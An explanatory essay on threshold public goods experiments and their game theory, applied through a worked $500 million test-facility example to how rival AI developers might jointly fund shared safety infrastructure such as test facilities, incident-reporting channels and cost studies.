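# Threshold public goods experiments and joint funding of AI safety research by rival developers

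## Threshold public goods and the problem of paying for shared AI safety work

A threshold public good is something a group gets only if its members' contributions reach a fixed total, and everyone in the group then benefits, including those who contributed nothing. *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games* (Feige, 2016) gives two examples of groups trying to provide one: friends pooling money for a party, and countries trying to keep global warming below a critical level. Economists and psychologists have run laboratory experiments on these goods with paid volunteers since the late 1970s, also calling them "step-level" or "provision-point" public goods. The companies that train the most advanced AI models ("developers" from here on) may be in the same position, because some safety work would benefit all of them, and some of that work is useless until a large sum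 has been spent on it.

### What rivals would be paying for

A public good, such as clean air, is something one party can use without leaving less for others and without being able to shut them out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to free-ride by investing too little and waiting for others to invest.

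Shared safety infrastructure means safety work that several developers can use at once, such as a test facility, a set of evaluation tools, a channel for reporting incidents or a joint research fund. A company can benefit from this work without paying for it. Once someone publishes a good test for dangerous model behavior, a company that contributed nothing can run it immediately. A report of a flaw in one developer's safeguards helps every competitor with similar safeguards. If the shared work prevents a serious accident, the whole industry avoids the regulation and loss of trust that would have followed, regardless of whose model was at fault.

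A test facility is a less pure public good, because its owners could refuse to admit outsiders. Economists call this a club good. But outsiders who were refused entry would still benefit from any accidents the facility prevented elsewhere.

Suppose, as a running example with invented numbers, that five developers (n = 5) are considering a joint test facility that costs T = $500 million. The facility would be worth v = $200 million to each of them, whether or not they helped pay for it. No developer would build it alone, because it would spend $500 million to gain $200 million. Together, the five would gain $1 billion for $500 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $100 million and come out $100 million ahead. *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000) introduced the step return (SR), which is the group's total benefit divided by the cost. Here SR =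 nv/T = 5 × 200/500 = 2.

For now, the example assumes that each developer cares only about its own balance. Real rivals also care about who gets ahead, which makes joint funding harder.

### Why the threshold changes the problem

Much of the research on public goods uses a linear game, in which every dollar contributed adds a little to the benefit. In a linear version of the test facility, each dollar a developer pays would create $2 of benefit, split equally among the five at 40 cents each. If everyone pays $100 million, everyone receives $200 million, as before. But a developer that pays a dollar gets back only 40 cents, and so loses 60 cents. This holds for every dollar, whatever the other four do. If all five care only about their own balances, none of them pays.

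This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. Abele and Stasser (2005), in *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, point out that a threshold removes the dilemma's defining feature, because refusing is no longer always the better choice.

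The payoffs show why. Suppose a member starts with an endowment e and contributes c. In the basic game, which has no refund, the member ends up with:

e − c + v, if total contributions are at least T

e − c, if total contributions fall short of T

Contributions therefore produce no benefit unless they total at least T, and paying more than that adds nothing. A contributor is pivotal if its payment decides whether the total reaches T, and paying can then be the selfish choice. The table shows this for one of the five developers, given what the other four pay.

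| Paid by the other four | Needed to reach $500 million | Developer's net gain if it pays that amount | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 million | −$300 million | Pay nothing |
| $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million | Pay nothing |
| $300 million | $200 million | $0 | Indifferent |
| $400 million | $100 million | +$100 million | Pay $100 million |
| $450 million | $50 million | +$150 million | Pay $50 million |
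| $500 million | $0 | +$200 million | Pay nothing |

A developer does best by paying only when the others have put in more than $300 million but less than the full $500 million. If they have put in less than $300 million, filling the gap costs more than the facility is worth to any one developer, and if they have put in the full $500 million, the facility gets built anyway.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

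A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The threshold game has two kinds of equilibrium in which no player chooses at random.

In one equilibrium, nobody pays. If the other four give nothing, a developer that gives $100 million loses it. Feige derives this result by assuming that no single player can afford to reach the threshold, and Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, assume the same. A large AI developer might well have $500 million to spend, but nobody paying is still an equilibrium in the example because v is smaller than T, so a developer that funded the facility alone would spend more than it gained.

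In the other kind, the payments add up to exactly T, and no developer pays more than the good is worth to it. The equal split is an example. A developer that cuts its payment from $100 million to $90 million saves $10 million but loses a facility worth $200 million. A developer that raises its payment to $110 million spends $10 million more and gets nothing extra. No developer gains by changing its own payment, so the arrangement is stable.

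The equal split is only one of many arrangements in which no developer can gain by changing its own payment. In another, three developers pay $150 million each, one pays $50 million and the last pays nothing, which also adds up to $500 million. The group gains $500 million in both cases, but under the unequal split three developers gain $50 million each, one gains $150 million and the last gains the full $200 million. A developer asked for $300 million would refuse, because the facility is worth only $200 million to it.

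So the developers have to solve a coordination problem and a bargaining problem together. Each needs to believe that the others will pay, and each would like to pay the least. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) point out in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* that players in a repeated linear game can reward each other's generosity by matching it, but in a threshold game a player who gives more may lead the others to give less, since less is now needed from them. A developer that opens with a large pledge to the test facility could likewise lead its rivals to pledge less.

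In experiments, groups drift towards one kind of equilibrium or the other. Cadsby and Maynes ran two sessions with the same rules, threshold and reward. One group reached the threshold in 11 of 25 rounds and the other in only one. In the second group, two of the ten members paid almost nothing throughout, and by the last round nobody contributed anything. Feige finds the same split in earlier experiments, with some groups reaching the target repeatedly and others, under identical conditions, ending with nobody paying.

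Players abandoned equilibria more often than Cadsby and Maynes had expected. Some left an arrangement that met the threshold, especially an unequal one, presumably to push others into paying more. That ought to worry anyone planning a fund with annual payments, because developers who did worse in the first year's split could try to change it in the second.

*Steady steps versus sudden shifts* (Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf, 2021) tested whether people cooperate more in a threshold game than in a linear one. In groups of three, 120 participants played owners of lakeside businesses, who could treat each unit of pollution at their own expense or dump it. In the linear game, every unit dumped cost the group a fixed sum. In the threshold game, the group paid a single large penalty once its members had dumped more than half of the total. When all members had the same amount of pollution to deal with,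 they treated an estimated 12 percent of it in the linear game and about 35 percent in the threshold game. Participants in the threshold game were also more willing to treat more than half when the previous round had shown that the group needed it, but there was no clear sign of this in the linear game. That fits the table above, in which a developer pays because its payment decides the outcome. But the researchers deliberately set a target higher than people usually reach in linear games. With a low target, groups would have had no reason to do much more than it required.

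### Fear and greed

A member of the group can have two quite different reasons for not paying. One is fear that the money will be wasted because others hold back. The other is greed, the wish to have the benefit while others bear the cost. ("Fear" has a second meaning in this literature, as Kurzban et al. (2001) note: reluctance to give more than others give. Here it means only fear of waste.)

Fear that others won't pay can stop a developer from paying. Suppose the five developers agree on equal shares, all of which are needed, and each then decides privately whether to send its $100 million. If a developer thinks each of the other four will independently pay with probability p, then the facility gets built with probability p⁴ if it pays too. Its expected gain from paying is 200p⁴ − 100, in millions of dollars, which is positive only if p is above about 0.84. A developer that is 80 percent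 sure of each rival should therefore keep its money, even though it wants the facility and has no intention of cheating anyone.

Greed can't motivate a developer to hold back in that version, because the project would fail and the developer would gain nothing. It can once the shares are adjustable. If a developer expects the other four to cover its share by paying $125 million each, it can stay out and gain $200 million instead of $100 million. This expectation is plausible because the four would still gain $75 million each, so they would rather pay the extra than lose the facility.

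Fear and greed need different remedies. A promise to return the money if the target is missed addresses fear but not greed. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, compared this money-back guarantee with a "fair share" rule, which made everyone contribute if the effort succeeded and so left nothing to gain from free-riding. Over three replications, the guarantee did no better than the plain game, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. The researchers had predicted this. If people expect a guarantee to bring in everyone else's money, they have a new reason to keep their own. Under the fair-share rule, that expectation gives them no such reason, since a member who holds back has to pay anyway.

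Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, removed the motives one at a time. Twelve groups of five played three versions of a game in which the good required three contributors: one with both motives present, one without fear and one without greed. Both motives reduced contributions, and greed reduced them more. The two studies therefore agree that greed is important but disagree about whether removing fear helps. Neither result applies directly to the test facility. When only three of five members must pay, two can free-ride out of greed and the group still succeeds. When five equal shares are all required, any free-riding makes the group fail, so fear is probably the larger obstacle.

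### What happens in a laboratory session

Cadsby and Maynes use a fairly standard design. Ten people sit in a large room while an experimenter reads the instructions aloud. In every round each person receives 10 tokens and decides privately how many to contribute. The threshold is 25, 50 or 75 tokens, depending on the session, and if the group reaches it, everyone receives the same number of extra tokens. The same ten people play 14 or 25 rounds. Afterwards the experimenters exchange the tokens for Canadian dollars, and people typically earn a little under $30 for an hour and a half. They ran 45 sessions, varying the threshold, the reward, the refund rule and whether people could contribute some of their tokens or only all or none.

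Other researchers vary almost every element. Groups can be as small as two, as in the recycling task of *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026). Kas and colleagues reshuffled their groups of three every ten rounds. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, kept groups of six together for 20 rounds online. Each member had one coin per round to keep or invest, and if at least four invested, every member earned two coins. When this was the only project available, groups met the threshold in 71.4 percent of rounds.

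Members of fixed groups can build trust, hold grudges or give extra early on in the hope of teaching the others to follow. Five AI developers would know one another and expect to meet again, so fixed groups match their situation more closely than changing groups do.

Most participants in these experiments are students. Cadsby and Maynes recruited theirs from business and economics courses at two Canadian universities, and Kas and colleagues advertised in university buildings. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), a related experiment on coordination, used 606 Purdue University students, who earned $32.28 each on average. Pilgrim and colleagues recruited from an online platform, but their participants were still individuals playing for coins worth five pence.

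No one in these studies was deciding for an AI company, so applying their results to AI companies requires inference. The table of best choices holds for any party whose costs and benefits match those it assumes, whether a student or a corporation. The direction of an effect, such as larger rewards bringing in more money, has a fair chance of carrying over. Success rates are less likely to carry over, so a figure like 71.4 percent should not go into a forecast for five companies with $500 million at stake.

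## Finding out whether a safety project has a threshold and whether its size is known

The joint test facility has an obvious threshold, because an unfinished secure building is useless. Other safety projects have a less obvious threshold or none, and a fund with a fixed target would suit them badly. Even when a threshold exists, developers may not know how much money it takes to reach it, and in some experiments this uncertainty alone stopped people from paying.

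### Two questions for sorting projects

A designer can sort most projects by asking what happens to the benefit if total funding falls a tenth short, and whether one developer's extra money can make up for money that another withholds.

The test facility is a threshold good because it would provide no benefit with only $450 million in funding, and one developer could make up for another's $50 million shortfall by contributing an extra $50 million.

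Open-ended alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, generally has no threshold. If the budget falls a tenth short, the fund hires roughly a tenth fewer researchers and the rest carry on. This is close to the linear game, in which a developer that cares only about its own balance pays nothing. Parts of the research can still have thresholds, such as an experiment that yields little if the money for computing runs out halfway.

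The answer to the second question is often different for security. Suppose all five developers hold copies of a secret set of test questions about biological weapons. A thief needs only one copy, so the questions are only as safe as the least secure copy. If four developers each spend another $50 million on guarding their copies and the fifth leaves its copy on an ordinary server, their spending adds very little protection. Economists call this a weakest-link good, meaning that the smallest individual contribution sets its level. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, give protection against airplane hijacking and control of contagious diseases as examples.

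Many projects combine gradual benefits with a threshold. Vaccination, another of their examples, slows circulating variants a little with every dose, and enough of it also makes new variants less likely. A project can also have more than one threshold. Blomquist and colleagues point out that AI safety tools, unlike clean air, need people to maintain them. The test facility would therefore need $500 million to open and then a minimum budget each year to stay open.

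The funding rule can change the answers too. If the developers pool their security money and spend it wherever security is worst, a larger contribution from one developer can again make up for a smaller one from another. They would have to let the common fund pay for a rival's security, which some might find hard to accept.

### A hard case: sharing incident reports

Incident sharing is harder to classify. Suppose the five developers are considering a channel for reporting safety failures that is useful only once four of them join. With one or two members, nobody could tell how common a failure is across the industry. Reports couldn't be anonymous either, because with two members, each would know whose failure it was reading about.

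This channel has a threshold, but the designer has to count it in members, not dollars. A rich developer can't make up for an absent one, because it can't report another company's incidents. The channel also isn't a weakest-link good, since it works without the fifth developer.

Whether a developer has a selfish reason to join depends on who can read the reports. Suppose each of the other four developers joins independently with probability p. The channel needs four members, so if the reports are public, joining helps a developer only when exactly three others join. The probability of that is 4p³(1 − p), which peaks at 42 percent when p is 75 percent. So even in the best case, a developer has a selfish reason to join only if joining costs less than 42 percent of what the channel is worth to it. If only members can read the reports, joining helps whenever at least three others join, which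 has a probability of 74 percent at the same p.

At p = 90 percent the two figures are 29 and 95 percent. As developers become more confident in one another, each has less reason to join a public channel and more reason to join a members-only one. But closing the channel deprives everyone outside it of the safety information.

The channel may not need four members to be useful. A warning about a new way around a safeguard helps rivals even if nobody files another report, but statistics on how often failures happen need reports from most of the industry. Two developers could therefore start exchanging warnings now and leave the statistics until others have joined.

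### A model with a threshold counted in people

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model a similar problem: whether people in AI will follow voluntary ethics and safety guidelines when following them is costly. They divide a population of 100 into groups of N members. Each member has an endowment b and can cooperate, which costs a fraction c of it, or defect, which costs nothing. If the share of cooperators in a group reaches a threshold p*, the group is safe. If not, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r. On average, members end up with:

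| | Enough members cooperate | Too few cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b(1 − c) | b(1 − c − rm) |
| Defector | b | b(1 − rm) |

Within a group, defectors do better than cooperators by cb. But a pivotal member who cooperates spends cb and saves rmb, so that member is better off cooperating if rm is larger than c. For the test facility, rmb corresponds to the $200 million benefit and cb to a $100 million share.

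Members of this population copy each other instead of doing that calculation. At each step, one member compares its results with those of another drawn at random, and the better the other is doing, the more likely the first is to copy the other's choice. Members also occasionally switch at random. Cooperation spreads only if cooperators do better on average than defectors.

In the simulations, cooperation did better when its cost was low, when the expected loss rm was large, when groups were small and when a smaller share of members had to cooperate. Even a very low cost did not guarantee success. r and m mattered only through their product, so a 10 percent risk of losing everything had the same effect as a certain loss of 10 percent. LaCroix and Mohseni were most surprised by how strong the effect of group size was. In a large group, one member's choice hardly changes the outcome, while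 defectors always save the cost.

The simulations covered groups of up to 20, so five developers would be a small group, which is mildly encouraging. But several of the assumptions fit AI developers badly.

LaCroix and Mohseni assume a threshold and justify it by pointing to treaties that take effect only after enough countries ratify them. But a treaty's drafters write that number into the text. Nobody has shown that AI research becomes safe once a certain share of researchers follow a guideline, and the benefit could just as well grow with each additional researcher who follows it.

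In the simulations, the harm also stays inside the group that failed, which is one reason small groups do so well. A person who cooperates in a group of one is safe whatever anyone else does. An accident at one AI company could hurt all of them. If so, a small circle of careful developers would still be exposed to accidents at other companies, and the advice to work in small, independent groups would be much weaker.

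The model's learning process is also a poor match. Five companies can't watch dozens of similar groups and copy the successful ones, but they can plan ahead, bargain and remember who let them down, which the simulated members can't. The model also assumes that everyone who promises to cooperate does so, whereas people in the experiments below often broke such promises. LaCroix and Mohseni treat their results as tentative hypotheses that need evidence.

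One of those hypotheses, that a larger expected loss brings more cooperation, does have experimental support. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members could each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it all, depending on the treatment.

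A member who gave the fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A member who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 when the risk of loss was 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Five of the ten groups facing the 90 percent risk reached the target, and the other five narrowly missed it. Only one of ten groups reached it at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent.

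So the size of v matters, and for safety work v usually depends on a guess about risk. The $200 million in the running example might be the value of a 10-point cut in the probability of an accident that would cost a developer $2 billion. A developer that expects only a 4-point cut would value the facility at $80 million and refuse to pay $100 million for it. Half the groups failed at the 90 percent risk, even though they knew the target and a successful group did five times as well as a group that gave nothing.

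### What an uncertain threshold does to the reason for paying

The example so far has assumed that the test facility costs exactly $500 million, but real construction estimates are ranges. Suppose the true cost T is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width W, and developers must pay before they learn it, with no refund if the total is too small. While total contributions are within that range, each extra dollar raises the probability of success by 1/W, so it is worth v/W to the developer that gives it. If the facility's value to that developer, v, is $200 million, giving another dollar pays only if W is less than $200 million.

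| Possible cost of the facility | W | Value of an extra dollar to its giver | Value of an extra dollar to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450–550 million | $100 million | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| $400–600 million | $200 million | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| $300–700 million | $400 million | $0.50 | $2.50 |

The average cost is $500 million in every row. In the top row, the developers can agree to pay $110 million each, which covers even the highest cost and leaves each of them $90 million ahead. Each developer keeps paying because cutting its payment by $10 million would lower the probability of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth $20 million to it.

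Now suppose the range is $300–700 million and the developers agree to pay $140 million each. A developer that pays gains $60 million. If it pays nothing, the other four's $560 million still has a 65 percent chance of being enough, which is worth $130 million to it. Every developer has the same incentive not to pay, so the only equilibrium left is the one where nobody pays, even though all five would be better off if everyone did.

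Unlike fear, this problem remains even when developers trust each other. If the range of possible thresholds is wide enough, a developer that trusts the others completely still does better by holding back, so the uncertainty turns the threshold game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Adding a sixth developer wouldn't help, because it would raise the benefit to the group but not how much a developer benefits from each dollar it gives.

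The calculation holds only if every cost in the range is equally likely. If costs near $500 million are more likely than costs near the ends, a dollar that takes the total past $500 million is worth more than v/W, and a dollar near the top of the range is worth less. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) works out when cooperation is stable for any curve along which risk falls as contributions rise, and finds that the curve's shape can strongly affect whether groups can cooperate.

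### Testing the prediction with climate games

The experiments on this question come from research on climate change, where countries must cut emissions enough to avoid a tipping point without knowing exactly where it lies. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared a known threshold of 150 units with one that could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Groups of ten contributed about 151 units on average when they knew the threshold and about 77 when they didn't, which was too little even for the lowest possible threshold. Uncertainty about how much damage the group would suffer had no such effect.

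Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested whether there is a dividing line like the one at $200 million in the running example. At the University of Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 apiece and ten more at €1 apiece, and put any number of them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group missed the threshold, each player lost €15.

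A chip from the expensive batch cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that came back. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 gives a cutoff of about 15.8 chips, by the same reasoning as v/W, with €15 in place of v. If the range of possible thresholds is narrower than that, an equilibrium exists in which the group makes itself completely safe, but if it is wider, the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

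Eight of ten groups reached the known threshold of 150. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 145 to 155, four groups gave enough to guarantee success and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of it. Every group failed when the range was 140–160 or 135–165, and with 100–200 only one group had any chance of success, at 7 percent. The 145–155 and 140–160 games must have looked much the same to players, yet the results changed about where theory predicted. Players did give something in the wider ranges, where theory predicted they would give nothing, and many gave their ten cheap chips, but these contributions were too small to make success likely.

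*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, also describes evidence that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so the experiments don't give a designer a reason to avoid mentioning a threshold.

### An experiment that disagrees

Carlsson and colleagues ran a similar game in Vienna and got a different result. In the ordinary version, only the group's total counted, and the threshold was either known to be 150 tokens or known only to lie within 140–160 or 100–200. They also ran a weakest-link version, in which every member had to reach the threshold individually. They divided the numbers by ten for this version, so when the threshold was known, each member had to give at least 15 of their 20 tokens.

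All 580 participants first played a round without communicating and without learning the result. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups. Before the second round, each member proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. The table compares the Magdeburg results with Vienna's second round because players in Magdeburg had also made proposals and pledges. For uncertain thresholds, the figures are the average probability that a group's contributions would reach the threshold.

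| Threshold | Magdeburg, contributions summed | Vienna, contributions summed | Vienna, weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Narrow range | 0% | 74% | 46% |
| Wide range | Under 1% | 50% | 15% |

In the Vienna experiment, uncertainty about the threshold made no significant difference when contributions were summed, but it badly hurt the weakest-link groups. Theory predicts almost the opposite. When contributions are summed and the range of possible thresholds is wide, the only equilibrium in which everyone contributes the same amount is the one where everyone gives nothing. In the weakest-link game, any one player's choice can still make the group fail, so there are still equilibria with high contributions.

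A few players who gave nothing caused the weakest-link groups to fail. Average contributions barely changed with uncertainty, but with the wide range 5 percent of players gave nothing, compared with none when the threshold was known, and the others could not make up for them. At that rate, about 40 percent of groups of ten would include at least one such player, which matches the 40 percent of wide-range groups that were certain to fail. In groups of five, the figure would be 23 percent. For developers guarding a common secret, even a small chance that each one neglects its security adds up to a sizeable chance of a leak.

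Pledges helped both kinds of group. With a known threshold, success rose from 30 to 60 percent in the summed game and from 30 to 90 percent in the weakest-link game. With the wide range, it rose from 37 to 50 percent in the summed game and from 2 to 15 percent in the weakest-link game. The round with pledges always came second, so practice might explain some of the gain, although players had received no feedback to learn from. They tended to pledge more than they had given in the first round, and on average they gave about what they pledged. Such communication may explain why the two experiments disagree.

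### What could reconcile the results

Price differences explain most of the disagreement for the narrow range. The last ten tokens cost €0.50 each in Vienna, against €1 in Magdeburg. Using the Vienna price moves the dividing line to 15/0.45, or about 33 tokens. The 140–160 range is 20 tokens wide, which is below the line in Vienna but above it in Magdeburg. Theory therefore allows success in Vienna but not in Magdeburg, which matches the results.

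The wide range lies far outside the line in both, so the conflict there is real. The price of keeping a pledge may still explain part of it. Suppose a player has pledged 20 tokens but considers giving only 10, in a group whose total stays within the range. In Magdeburg, breaking the pledge saves €10 and adds €2 in expected losses, a net gain of €8. In Vienna, the net gain is only €3. Many people might keep a pledge when breaking it earns them €3 but break it when doing so earns them €8.

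Carlsson and colleagues emphasize that players in Vienna kept their pledges and players in Magdeburg didn't. In Magdeburg, though, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged when the threshold was known, and only 18 percent did when its range was 100–200. Pointing to broken pledges doesn't explain why people were more honest in Vienna. One possible reason is that the Magdeburg players had five practice rounds, in which they could see others break their word. Barrett and Dannenberg found no significant correlation between what people gave in practice and in the real round, which counts a little against this explanation, though practice could have made everyone equally cynical.

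The small sample is another reason for caution, since each version of the Vienna game had only eight or ten groups. Carlsson and colleagues had calculated that this was enough to detect a collapse like the one in Magdeburg, but so few groups could easily miss a fall of 20 percentage points. Their result rules out the claim that an uncertain threshold always destroys cooperation, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is harmless.

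The safest reading is that developers would pay for the test facility if the range were narrow, but that with a wide range, funding would depend on their keeping promises against their own interest. In the $300–700 million case, a developer would gain $70 million by breaking its promise. Neither experiment shows how companies behave with that much money at stake, so relying on them to keep their promises would be a large risk for the fund.

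### Applying the climate experiments to AI safety policies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this research to AI. Frontier safety policies are documents in which developers say which dangerous capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on prevention and neglect what the companies would do together if prevention failed. Citing the 2014 climate experiment, he writes that cooperation collapses when the location or consequences of a catastrophic threshold are uncertain, and that developers who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins face the same problem.

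Barrett and Dannenberg state that uncertainty about the threshold's location undermines cooperation, while uncertainty about the damage leaves it unaffected. This matters for AI because people disagree enormously about how bad an accident would be. If the climate results carry over, developers can fund a project together without settling that disagreement, as long as each expects a large enough loss on average.

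Mengesha also gives a different reason for the collapse, which is the fear problem: people who are unsure how others will respond stop expecting joint action. He proposes a registry where developers, cloud providers and governments would file plans for what they would do in given scenarios, so that each could see the others' intentions. The registry might well help developers who would pay if they trusted their rivals. It would help less when the range is so wide that a developer does better by holding back even if it knows the others will pay.

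"Threshold" can also mean either the point at which danger begins or the contribution needed to avoid it. In the climate game, these are the same number. In AI, an engineer may know quite precisely what a secure test facility costs even if nobody knows at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous. The climate results apply directly to a goal like "enough safety research to prevent a catastrophe", whose cost nobody can state, but they are much less of a worry for the facility.

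Mengesha reports that Anthropic, in proposing transparency rules, noted that developers can lower their required safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. This suggests a weakest-link problem, because if several developers adopted that rule, the least careful of them could set the level of safeguards for all.

### Narrowing the range

The obvious remedy is to find out what the project costs. Suppose a $10 million engineering study could narrow the range from $300–700 million to $450–550 million. Self-interested developers would pay nothing before the study, but afterward each could pay $110 million for a net gain of $90 million. A single developer could expect to profit from funding the whole study if it thought the study had more than a one-in-nine chance of getting the facility built.

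But a study that narrows the range by too little may achieve nothing. Even cutting W from $400 million to $250 million would leave every developer's best choice unchanged. Barrett and Dannenberg make this point about early warnings of climate tipping points, which can also be false or come too late to act on. A cost study for an AI test facility could similarly go out of date if new models needed more computing power or tighter security than the engineers had planned for. The study might also show that the facility costs more than the $1 billion it is worth to the group, in which case the developers should drop it.

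People also seem to do better when they can see one another looking for information. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, gave pairs of players 10 units each, of which they could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20, and reaching it earned each player 15. Without hints, pairs reached it 27 percent of the time. When players could buy a private hint about the threshold that was right 90 percent of the time, success rose to 39 percent. When each could also see whether the other had bought a hint, though not what it said, success rose to 50 percent. Among pairs in that group who both bought one, it was 69 percent. Buyers gave more when they saw that their partner had also bought a hint, and less when they saw that their partner hadn't.

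This suggests having all five developers send engineers to work on the cost study, so that each can see the others are taking the project seriously. However, the evidence comes from pairs with only two possible thresholds. Stangenberg and Xu cite an experiment by Deb and colleagues (2024) in which buying information reduced provision in groups of four whose members faced different risks. Developers also differ in size and exposure, so their situation may be closer to that of these groups.

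Some goals, such as "making advanced AI secure", are too vague for any cost study. A fund could instead price a secure building, then a set of tests to run in it, then a team to run them. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend splitting up AI guidelines in a similar way, because people are less likely to accept a whole package than any one policy in it. If a developer has a 90 percent chance of accepting each of five proposals, and its decisions are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of accepting all five.

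Splitting a project into stages works best when each stage is useful on its own. Tests that developers can run in their own offices are worth having even if the building never opens. The building's foundations aren't worth having without the rest, so a developer asked to pay for them still has to estimate the cost of everything that comes after, and calling them "stage one" doesn't narrow the range of that estimate.

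Staging also creates a new opportunity for greed. As work proceeds, the remaining cost shrinks and becomes easier to estimate. Once it falls below $200 million, each of the five would rather finish the facility alone than lose it, so each can refuse to make the last payment in the hope that another will.

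## Setting the target and estimating the chance of success

Even if the engineers have settled on a cost of $500 million for the test facility, the fund's designer can still offer a smaller version, invite more or fewer developers, or raise money at the same time as other safety projects. Experiments show that each of these choices can change how often groups succeed.

### What the step return predicts

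The test facility has a step return (SR = nv/T) of 2. If SR were below 1, the facility would cost more than it was worth to all five developers together. If SR were above 5, v would be larger than T, and any developer would gain by building the facility alone. A group of n equal members therefore needs joint funding only when SR is between 1 and n.

Croson and Marks pooled earlier experiments to see which features of a game went with a higher success rate, the share of groups or rounds that reach the threshold. According to Feige's summary, the success rate was significantly higher with a higher step return, with a full refund and with face-to-face discussion. It was significantly lower in larger groups and in games where members had to give everything or nothing. The evidence on discussion came from two versions of one experiment.

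Croson and Marks also ran their own experiment with low, medium and high step returns. Groups with a higher step return contributed more and succeeded more often. But there were only four groups at each level, and all of them got their contributions back if they failed.

In seven of the eight experiments in Feige's review that varied the stakes, groups also succeeded more often when the good was worth more. In the exception, Czap and colleagues (2010) raised the reward and the target together, and the step return rose overall. People gave more but reached the target less often. Feige suspects that the higher target made it harder to settle on who should pay what. If so, a designer should be wary of improving the step return by adding features to the facility, even when the features are worth more than they cost.

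The result on all-or-nothing payments counts against a fixed membership fee of $100 million, because developers who can pay any amount can cover a small shortfall. But nobody seems to have tested the effect of all-or-nothing payments while keeping everything else the same. Cadsby and Maynes found lower success with all-or-nothing payments across 28 groups, which also differed in refunds, rewards and number of rounds. Feige identifies one closely matched pair of groups in their data, and both reached the target in 3 of 14 rounds.

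### Ratio or difference?

Cadsby and Maynes had proposed a different measure, the net reward, which is what a member gains after paying an equal share: v − T/n. They then tested it against the step return in an adversarial collaboration with Croson and Marks (Cadsby, Croson and colleagues 2008, *Step return versus net reward*). The step return predicted success better, at least on average over all rounds.

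The two measures can lead to different decisions. Suppose the designer could leave out one wing of the facility, which would save $100 million but make the facility worth $20 million less to each developer.

| | Full version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (T) | $500 million | $400 million |
| Value to each developer (v) | $200 million | $180 million |
| Equal share (T/n) | $100 million | $80 million |
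| Net reward (v − T/n) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Step return (nv/T) | 2 | 2.25 |

The smaller version is more likely to be funded if judged by the step return, and equally likely if judged by net reward. The group gains $500 million with either version, so it loses nothing by choosing the smaller one. This works only if the smaller facility is useful by itself.

### An index based on the risk of paying in vain

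Feige gives a reason why the ratio should matter and a formula that combines it with group size. He supposes that the group has already agreed on equal shares of T/n and that each member then decides privately whether to pay. The group gets the good only if every member pays. Otherwise, those who paid get back a fraction r < 1 of their money.

A member who pays gains v − T/n if all the others pay too, and loses (1 − r)T/n if any of them doesn't. Let Q be the probability that all the others pay. Paying is the better choice if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

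Q(v − T/n) > (1 − Q)(1 − r)T/n

Moving every term with Q to the left and dividing by T/n gives:

Q > (1 − r)/(SR − r)

If each of the n − 1 others pays independently with probability s, then Q = sⁿ⁻¹, and paying is better only if:

s > ((1 − r)/(SR − r))^(1/(n−1))

With five developers and a step return of 2, the right-hand side is about 0.84, the same confidence level that the fear calculation gave earlier. Feige's index is what remains above it:

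p = 1 − ((1 − r)/(SR − r))^(1/(n−1))

(Here p is the index, and s is a developer's confidence in each rival, which earlier examples called p.)

The index is the fraction of all confidence levels, from 0 to 1, at which a member does better by paying. A low p means that members have to be almost certain the others will pay before paying is worthwhile. In this game a developer loses as much when one rival fails to pay as when four do, although being the only one to pay is probably the outcome members fear most. Feige takes the idea behind the index from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that players are more likely to reach an equilibrium if its strategy is the best reply to a wider range of beliefs about the others.

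| Design, without refund | n | SR | Confidence needed in each other developer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test facility | 5 | 2 | 84% | 0.16 |
| Smaller version | 5 | 2.25 | 82% | 0.18 |
| Facility worth $500 million to each | 5 | 5 | 67% | 0.33 |
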